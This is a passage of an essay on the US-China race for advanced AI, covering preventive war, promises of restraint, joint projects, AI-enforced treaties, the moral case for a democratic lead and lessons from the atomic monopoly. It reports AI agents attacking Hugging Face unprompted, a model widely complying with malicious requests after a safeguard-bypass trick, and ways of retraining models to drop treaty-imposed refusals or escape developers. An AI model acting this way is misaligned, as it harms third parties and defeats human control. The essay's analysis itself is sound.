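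Much of the disagreement is about whether leaders will see the danger in time to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, lean towards the doubters for now. They think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again, especially if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

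An attack could begin with Taiwan rather than a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion would cut off the West's chip supply and could let China take the lead in AI. A Chinese government that feared a permanent American lead would therefore have an additional reason to invade.

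In 2026, researchers at RAND proposed ways to keep the peace without threatening to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to stay close to the front in AI and to disperse, hide and harden its own facilities, so that nobody could gain by striking them. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends making AI facilities more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whether or not the United States wins the race.

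These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not make the rival less afraid of what the finished AI could do. They might even lead it to attack before the defences are ready. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres.

Mazarr replies that the rival has much less to fear than MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and to take years to turn into factories and weapons. The model supports him if the rival's position weakens slowly enough. With *c* at 3, a rival facing a sudden loss of 0.4 of its chance of winning would attack. If the same loss were spread evenly over eight periods, the other state could offer enough in each period to keep the peace, but four periods would be too few.

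A period in the model is about as long as two governments need to reach a bargain and carry it out. US-Chinese negotiations can take years, but an intelligence explosion might take months. The argument about preventive war, like the argument about dominance, therefore depends largely on the disputed question of how fast AI would progress once it did most of the research.

### Guarantees against subordination

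In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into protecting the project, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Retaliation is difficult against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Reassurance addresses the fear that would lead the rival to attack.

Patell and Guest study a policy of "restraint", in which the United States would promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They think the promise could be useful even if rivals didn't fully believe it. In their model, a rival attacks if the expected harm from American domination is greater than the harm from a war. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can make a country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 50% chance that it would then use its dominance. The combined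 chance is one in eight, so the rival would attack only if it thought domination would be more than eight times as bad as war. A guarantee that halved only the last of these chances would raise that threshold to 16 times.

The guarantee may not have to last forever either. Patell and Guest point out that a rival expecting to catch up needs protection only until it does.

They see two main reasons why a future winner might break its word. First, a penalty that looks large today might be trivial for a country that AI has made vastly richer. Second, the people in charge might be replaced or change their minds. A president who sincerely promised restraint could have an aggressive successor, and adversaries might expect anyone with that much power to be tempted.

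Many of the usual ways of showing good faith fail. States often show that they are sincere by making a sacrifice, but a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would make the same sacrifice, because avoiding an attack in the meantime would be worth even more to it than to an honest state. A public promise is slightly better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if that damage at least equals what the government would gain by dominating its rivals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be unable to once the United States was dominant.

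Laws could make the promise somewhat harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. They warn that the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a brief attack by machines might not have counted.

The United States could also hand over something valuable that it would lose if it attacked. Money might be worth too little after an economic boom, so Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. A more practical idea is to put many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To keep the chips, the United States would have to capture them at the same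 moment as it attacked its rival, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone. For this to work, the host would need to notice the attack and act at once, and the chips would have to be a large enough share of the total for their loss to hurt.

Some guarantees would take away the ability to attack. The United States could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, or missiles that switch themselves off when they enter certain countries' airspace. The missiles are easier to trust because they only need to detect their location, whereas the retaliatory weapons need a system to determine who started a war, and either side might try to fool it. In both cases, the rival would have to check that nobody had removed the limits and that the United States had no other weapons powerful enough to use instead.

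Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control over its own forces today. If a rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use that power, they think a believable promise would require great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Smaller measures might be enough for a rival that was merely worried.

### Shared benefits and a joint project

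A leading state could also promise the others a share of what AI produces, as Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, lists distributing AI's benefits worldwide among the tasks for international cooperation. Sharing could cost the leading state little. If its economy became a hundred times as large as a rival's, it could double the rival's income by giving up 1 per cent of its own.

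The rival could easily check that the winner's payment had arrived, but could not be sure that next year's would. It would still depend on the winner's goodwill, which is what it feared in the first place. Chips, power stations and copies of the best models would be more reassuring, because the rival would still have them if the winner stopped sharing. Handing them over would also reduce the shift in power. But a government racing for a lead would find them the hardest things to share.

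Governments could instead build the most advanced AI together. No single state would win, so the arrangement would not depend on a winner's promise. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to concentrate this research in an international monopoly, modelled on the Baruch Plan and other 1940s plans for atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project.

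A joint project would depend on no member being able to take it over. The country that hosted the data centres could seize them, and any member could copy the models and leave. To prevent this, the members could divide the chips among several countries so that none had enough to continue alone. They could also give each member a way to shut the project down, like the "joint off-switches" that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

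Members would find it easier to watch a shared laboratory than a rival's, since their own staff would work there. But they would still have to make sure nobody was also running a secret one, and experience from the joint project would make a secret laboratory more productive. Patell and Guest think ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power within a country. A project open only to the United States and its allies would avoid some of these disputes, but China would have as much reason as before to fear the result.

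Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious arrangement, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to use different hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products and keep unapproved ones out of their markets. The cartel would make other promises easier to check, though it would not guarantee anyone's safety.

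### Treaties that AI systems enforce

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a treaty that neither side could break. Two countries would train all their military and police AI systems, including robots, to obey its terms. If one country's leaders ordered a forbidden attack, their forces would refuse. MacAskill thinks both countries would probably want some treaties of this kind, to avoid the waste of war.

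This is the most direct answer to the commitment problem, because the winner would keep its promise even if it no longer wanted to. Each country would have to confirm that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill expects this to be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI's goals from its internal workings. The weaker country would also need its own tools for this, since it would have no reason to trust tools made by its rival.

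Patell and Guest identify several ways around such a system. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so an inspection would soon be out of date. A loyal AI might help design a successor that was not loyal, so each generation would have to refuse to build a new one without the same guarantee. An AI could also keep strictly to the treaty while doing research that led to a new weapon, which people or simpler machines could then use.

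Making the guarantee permanent would create new dangers. Engineers who discover a mistake may need to change an AI's goals, and the treaty would stop them. Patell and Guest add that a method for permanently fixing respect for other countries' sovereignty could also fix much worse principles. Rendall and colleagues note that states could use binding commitments for coercion as well as cooperation. A state could, for example, programme its forces to carry out a threat that its leaders would otherwise be too frightened to act on.

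The treaty might also come too late, because it requires AI that can run an army and that people understand well enough to trust with one. The leading country might gain a dangerous advantage before anyone could build such a system, so its rivals would need some other reassurance in the meantime.

### A convention before the explosion

MacAskill's *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), part of a Forethought series on an international AGI project, proposes a way to deal with the problem of timing. The United States would commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI development for a month once an intelligence explosion was about to begin. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic data, would decide when that point had come. During the month, governments would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources and other matters.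 Any country that verifiably paused its own programme could send delegates, though the United States would probably have the final say.

The pause would have to come late enough for leaders to take the danger seriously, but early enough that no country was already far more powerful than the rest. Other countries could then still threaten to steal models, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the United States would have a reason to bargain. Pausing would also reduce the risk of an attack on the US programme.

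A month is little time to negotiate so many treaties, and pausing for even that long is risky for a country with a small lead. If the United States were about four months ahead, a rival that secretly kept working could close a quarter of the gap. MacAskill acknowledges that the plan works best if the leader is well ahead and the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If it took only weeks, the convention might meet too late.

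The larger difficulty is that the treaties would have to last after the other countries had lost their power to enforce them. MacAskill suggests that American leaders might comply anyway, because they would give up little compared with the enormous wealth that AI would bring, and because they act on ideals as well as self-interest. This relies on the goodwill of whoever governs the United States at the time. The convention could also require all further development to take place in an international project. That would limit what American leaders could do, but they would have to agree to it while they were still ahead and could refuse.

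## Whose values would prevail, and the moral case for winning

In the models of racing and preventive attack, the rivals are interchangeable, so coming second would be as bad for Washington as for Beijing. But many people who want the United States to win believe a Chinese victory would be a moral catastrophe as well as a strategic defeat, because a one-party state could then decide, indefinitely, how everyone else lives.

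### The case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner based this argument on the record of the Chinese Communist Party. *Situational Awareness* cites the 40 to 80 million deaths that some estimates attribute to Mao Zedong's rule, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and police who call in families when a child overseas attends a protest. He argued that superintelligence could let the Party completely enforce its own idea of the truth. He admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thought the history of such dictatorships was reason not to count on this. He also thought a safety treaty was fanciful, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good.

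Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a similar position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no reason for it to favour freedom, since it can help either side in a conflict. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his conclusion that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries". Under his plan, which he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

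Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. But he would have democracies slow down only by as much as they lead, so that China does not pass them. His reasons are that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies are working to prevent, and that if those risks did not end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises the passage that sets this limit on slowing down.

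Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is only about four months on Epoch AI's index. Unless the lead grows or China slows down too, the commitment to stay ahead rules out most of that extra time.

Amodei kept the condition in a sequel published on 30 November 2026. By then Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the sequel's proposals for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

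Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes that line and replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree about whether to risk so much for a deal, but much less about who should win if there is no deal.

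Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper imagined two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, China does not match them until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster, using it in its army and security services, and running cheap data centres across poorer countries. Even then, China does not shut down its rivals or rule the world.

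Anthropic's moral argument is mainly that AI would free authoritarian rulers from depending on human police. In Xinjiang, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. In written testimony to American senators, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, argued that decisions made now would determine whether democratic or authoritarian values set the standard (Chhabra, 2025).

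The moral case for winning has three premises: the rival would use dominance to entrench its rule, one's own side would not, and the winner would stay in control of its AI. It also depends on the assumption that being first determines whose values spread.

### How values spread

Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, questions that last assumption. His *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) describes three ways that competition over AI could decide whose values spread.

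Under "breakaway tech dominance", a country's values spread because of its power. Britain's steam engines and mechanised looms helped carry its law, language and institutions around the world. If AI works the same way, the United States needs only to stay ahead for its values to spread. Drexel thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to get far enough ahead, because Chinese laboratories trail by only months and many researchers doubt that AI will suddenly start improving itself very quickly. Chinese laboratories are still close behind, but the doubts about self-improvement are less convincing than they were in June. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

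Drexel's next model is "encoded values", in which countries build their values into technology and sell it. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and poorer countries that buy Chinese "smart city" systems get surveillance as part of them. A country can spread its values this way without having the best AI model. McDonald similarly argues in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to use AI at scale matters far more than being first at the frontier.

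Inventing a technology does not guarantee that the inventor's values will prevail either. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China, with help from American companies, turned its part into a system of censorship and surveillance. Drexel thinks China has a clear plan for authoritarian AI while the United States mostly waits for its courts to react, so he wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for.

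The remaining model, "emergent control regimes", concerns rules that rivals gradually come to share, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which nobody in 1945 could have predicted. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 helped bring about the agency. It also served American interests by winning the United States goodwill and pushing the Soviet Union into building reactors for other countries at great expense. Drexel thinks the United States, with its many allies, is better placed than China to write such rules for AI.

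Drexel had earlier put much more weight on superiority. In *Promethean Rivalry*, he argued that cooperation with China was so unlikely that even near-equal capabilities would be dangerous, since each side would lower its standards to keep up. He concluded that the United States had to pursue decisive technical superiority. In the 2026 essay, he still wants America to compete hard but calls the fixation on a winner-take-all race misguided.

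If he is right, the moral stakes are large, but most losses could be reversed. A city can replace Chinese cameras, though at a cost, and governments can renegotiate a treaty. Of the three models, only breakaway dominance could make a loss permanent.

### What a Chinese victory would change

The Party's record is strong evidence that it would use AI to tighten its control at home. But the repression in Xinjiang happened while China was behind in AI, and a country that reached AGI late could still use it to make its regime permanent. An American victory would not by itself free anyone in China. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement would have guaranteed the Party that nobody would interfere in its affairs. To end repression there, the winner would have to permanently deny China advanced AI or force a change of government.

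Most of the moral difference between an American and a Chinese victory therefore lies outside China, where the record offers less evidence. Anthropic points out that exports of Chinese surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Aschenbrenner cited the threats against Taiwan and the Party's wish for a world order centred on China. These are good reasons to fear Chinese influence and a war over Taiwan, but weaker evidence that China would try to rule the world. However, a government that never planned to do so might still try if AI made it easy and safe.

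The record may also understate the danger. After Mao died in 1976, his successors abandoned much of his programme, and hundreds of millions of people became less poor. A ruler who used AI to avoid both death and opposition would have no successors to change course.

### Whether one's own side would stay democratic

Aschenbrenner wrote that anybody with this much power would find it difficult to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and impose a grand plan on humanity, and he hoped that the American constitution would prevent this. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

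Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would make a coup easier in the United States as well as in China. The United States would still have courts, elections and a free press, but these work partly because soldiers and police respect them.

Power could also go to a company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the commercial race, Anthropic was winning it and was preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei is sincere, a democratic coalition that depended on a few companies for its military superiority would find it hard to regulate them.

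Even without a coup, AI could damage democracy in the country that built it. Drexel argues that American developers may already be doing democracy more harm than good through deepfakes, political messages aimed at individual voters, and algorithms that promote extreme content.

Good intentions might not keep a dominant country restrained for long. A government that wanted only to be safe when it was weak could come to want much more once it was powerful. Suppose a president could close North Korea's prison camps without risking soldiers' lives. Many decent people would demand it, and it might well be right. The same people would then ask for intervention in the next dictatorship, and later in democracies with cruel laws. Each intervention could be easier to justify than the one before, and no other country would be able to stop it.

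There is also little reason to think any present government's values deserve to last forever. In 1850 the United States was a democracy by the standards of its time, and slavery was legal in 15 of its states. Locking in its values then would have been a disaster. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it leaves room to correct mistakes, but that is also a reason not to let any one country dominate the world. His reasoning supports an American victory only if the United States would then use its power to keep other countries free to differ from one another and from the United States.

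Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that they do not need to trust their own side completely, only to think it less likely than the rival to abuse absolute power. The record of the past century makes this view reasonable. Democracies have waged unjust wars and governed colonies brutally, but they have also freed colonies and extended rights because voters and courts demanded it. That record is less reassuring about a government that no longer needed voters or courts.

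### Whether the winner would control its AI

The builders' values would not matter if they could not control what they built. The physicist Max Tegmark therefore argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

This became a practical concern in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Bauschard finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's predictions about China in the same essay, in which AI remains the obedient tool of familiar states. Bauschard describes that scenario as "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution".

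That is slightly unfair to Amodei, whose first worry about a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects would lose control. He argues that American companies are more careful. Anthropic gives some evidence for this. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

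These figures are mostly about misuse. A model can refuse to help criminals and still escape from its developers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. American companies also have the most capable agents, so more can go wrong, and they disclose more when it does. The evidence is therefore fairly good that American models are harder to misuse, but it is little help in predicting which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

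### How much worse a rival's victory would have to be

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much each premise matters. Let an American victory be worth 1, a Chinese victory *v*, and a catastrophe in which nobody keeps control 0. If the United States holds back, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. If it races, the chance of catastrophe rises to 25 per cent, but it wins in 80 per cent of the other cases. Racing is better when

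0.75(0.8 + 0.2*v*) > 0.9(0.5 + 0.5*v*)

which means that *v* must be below 0.5. Someone who thinks a Chinese-dominated future would be more than half as good as an American-dominated one should hold back.

If one in four American victories ends in a tyranny as bad as a Chinese victory, the threshold falls only slightly, to about 0.43. Doubts about control matter more. If an American victory is again worth 1 but racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 35 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.22. If racing raises that chance above 44 per cent, the United States should hold back even if a Chinese victory would be as bad as the catastrophe.

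Some people think permanent totalitarian rule would be worse than extinction, which makes *v* negative. If *v* is −1, holding back is worth nothing, and racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. A government can therefore justify more risk on moral grounds than it would accept out of fear for its own survival. It can justify a very high chance of killing everyone, including the people whose freedom it means to protect.

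### The same fear in China

In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. Liu asked readers to imagine Anthropic controlling the world's most advanced AI forever. He feared a society in which a few technology companies held most resources and a tiny minority used the best AI, while everyone else had only weak systems. The post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), compares the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu also felt forced to race, since other companies would develop their models whether or not he slowed down.

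Liu is an engineer, not an official, and he fears a company more than the American government. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he proposes giving everyone cheap, open access to the best AI. But each man believes that the other side would keep its power forever and that his own side would share it. The Chinese press, including the state-owned outlet Yicai, covered Liu's post sympathetically, and most online comments supported it.

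Many Chinese readers also doubt that American arguments about democracy are sincere. When Zhang explained Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years, the acquaintance could hardly believe the reasoning was so simple. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for commercial motives or a coordinated plan against China. Chinese engineers, who used to think they had much in common with their American colleagues, are becoming angry.

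Some American statements give them reason to worry. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), Aschenbrenner included "whether the CCP survives" among the things at stake. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that an American victory would mean the end of the regime. A freelance policy adviser argues in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that writing about AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act.

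Politer language would help only a little, because Chinese leaders would still have to consider what the United States could do with its lead and what it intended for them. If the United States promised to leave the Party in power, it would be abandoning the people whose repression is a large part of the moral case for winning, but if it promised to free them, the Party would have a strong reason to stop it from winning, by force if necessary.

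## What the historical comparisons show

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. It distrusted the Soviet Union about as much as its leaders now distrust China, but it neither conquered its rival nor stopped it from catching up. People on both sides of the debate about AI cite this case, along with the space race, the Opium Wars and the Spanish conquest of the Americas. To compare the cases, it helps to ask how long the lead lasted, whether the leader could use it to rule others, whether that rule lasted, and whether the loser's values disappeared.

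| Lead | Length | Rule over the loser? | Did it last? | Did the loser's values disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | 4 years | No | No | No |
| Soviet satellite, 1957 | 4 months | No | No | No |
| British industry over China, from 1839 | Decades | Partly | About a century | No, though they changed greatly |
| Spain over the Aztecs and Incas, from 1519 | Centuries or more | Yes | About 300 years | Largely |
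| American industry over Britain, from about 1900 | Decades | No | The economic lead did | No |

These are the cases people happen to cite, not a random sample, so counting them proves little. Asking why the outcomes differed is more useful.

### The American atomic monopoly

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let those who have it completely dominate those who do not, a situation "unseen since the advent of the atomic era". But American dominance in that era was far from complete, because for more than half of its nuclear monopoly the United States had only enough bombs to attack a handful of targets. It had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (1993).

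Even a much larger attack looked insufficient. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that December. The Chiefs expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe despite the bombing. Under the plan, the Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back as they had in the Second World War.

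The bomb was not much more useful in negotiations. American officials hoped it would make Stalin more willing to compromise, but at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 he became more stubborn, because he feared any concession would invite more pressure. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious about war and less flexible about everything else. It also gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which was a real gain but fell short of domination.

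The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb several years before the CIA had thought likely. The Soviet project had been small until August 1945, when Stalin turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Spies helped by supplying the design of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

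Although the monopoly was over, the United States remained far ahead in numbers. At the end of 1949, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only about three bombs. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that such superiority helps a state prevail in crises. Preble and Ruiz disagree in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026). They distinguish deterrence, which requires only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, from compelling an enemy to give something up. They examine four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and conclude that leaders found superiority irrelevant at best.

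The Cuban missile crisis is evidence that a state with a huge advantage will still compromise if the other side might destroy a few of its cities. The United States had many more nuclear weapons, yet President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis does not settle how much superiority matters, because the Soviet Union made the larger and more public retreat, and American superiority may have contributed to that.

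### The preventive war that nobody fought

Several American officers and officials wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found proposals for preventive war at high levels. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated one fought largely with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson helped write an official report which argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be defence.

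The idea reached the president in 1947. A board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini, headed by the physicist Karl Compton, concluded that only offensive measures would generally be effective against atomic attack, and that the United States should revise what it counted as aggression. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the paragraphs making this case so that Truman could consider them carefully. They acknowledged that the decision was political but did not argue against the change.

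The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined this period in an influential article, *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), whose title refers to the American advantage as seen by people who expected it to shrink. He argued that interest in preventive war was widespread in the early nuclear age, and that worry about the shifting balance influenced American strategy between 1949 and 1954. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses a later book in which he extended the argument to other periods. Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind about how common preventive motives were, but criticizes him for making too little of the difference between preventive war and pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack.

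Some of the boldest public calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force removed him from his post. The timing fits the theory of preventive war.

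The idea also appealed to civilians. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. *Russell and Preventive War* points out that many critics missed that the threat was conditional, and that Russell hoped the Soviet government would give in. But he admitted in 1959 that he had been prepared for war if it refused, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

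Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this partly to the ideal that America should not strike first, and partly to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet Union is the best historical evidence that a democracy might decline to use a decisive advantage, but it is weak evidence because the American advantage was not decisive. Attacking would have meant a long world war and probably the temporary loss of Western Europe. Truman's principles may have been enough to stop him, but nobody knows what he would have done with a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union in an afternoon without American casualties. A rival deciding whether to trust an American promise of restraint could fairly point this out.

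### How control failed and the bomb stayed

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect every country. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

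The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check that nobody else was building any. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, and the negotiations failed. A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would face the same timing problem if one country was already ahead.

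In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Matthew Rendall uses the history of the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale about how a dangerous technology becomes permanent. "Macrosecuritisation" is the process by which states come to treat something as a threat to all humanity that demands extraordinary measures. In 1946, many leading scientists and some politicians saw the bomb as such a threat. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the bomb for that reason.

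*My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what followed as an example of the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still control it but do not agree that it is dangerous. By the time they agree, armies, alliances and industries depend on it, and removing it is difficult and costly.

Rendall also argues that states keep nuclear weapons because they seem to make major wars rarer, while making the next one far worse. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, a president serving four years would face a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Each generation gets most of the benefit of deterrence and leaves most of the danger to others. Surveys suggest that people do not consciously reason this way. Many Americans and Russians have thought a nuclear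 war could well kill them, but few have named it among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they felt unable to do anything about it.

Rendall goes too far in saying that humanity will use nuclear weapons sooner or later, because this follows only if the yearly risk does not fall quickly enough. The explanation of why governments keep them does not depend on that prediction. The American stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 31,255 in 1967. By September 2023 it had fallen 88 per cent, to 3,748 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024), but after seven decades of experience with the danger it was still not close to zero.

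Rendall thinks the same process might apply to AI. Aligning AI may be a long, messy task with no point at which the danger is over, and companies may always be tempted to build one more profitable system. If so, the race could become permanent without anyone winning it. The atomic age locked in a technology and the hostility around it, but not the values of the country that had the technology first.

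Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the same period. He compares his proposed settlement to the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build the bomb. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 19 years after the American monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped write it, working with its rival to keep the bomb from other countries. The treaty is a good precedent for restraining third parties once the leading powers agree, but it is not evidence that a leader can persuade its main rival to stay behind.

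### Racing against a German bomb

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The original project began partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany turned out not to be racing to build one.

In 1941 a secret British study, the MAUD report, concluded that a uranium bomb was practical, could be ready by the end of 1943 and would probably be decisive. The report alerted Roosevelt to the possibility that Germany was working on one too, and in October he proposed that Britain and the United States correspond about the subject (International Churchill Society, 2013). German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, so the fear was reasonable. But in 1942 Germany decided not to make a serious effort to build a bomb, and the United States did most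 of its work on one after that.

In November 1944, American investigators found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined it out of fear of a German bomb, left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had a huge workforce and another enemy, Japan, to use the bomb against. Holloway thinks that Truman bombed Japan mainly to force it to surrender, but that he also expected the bomb to help him deal with Stalin.

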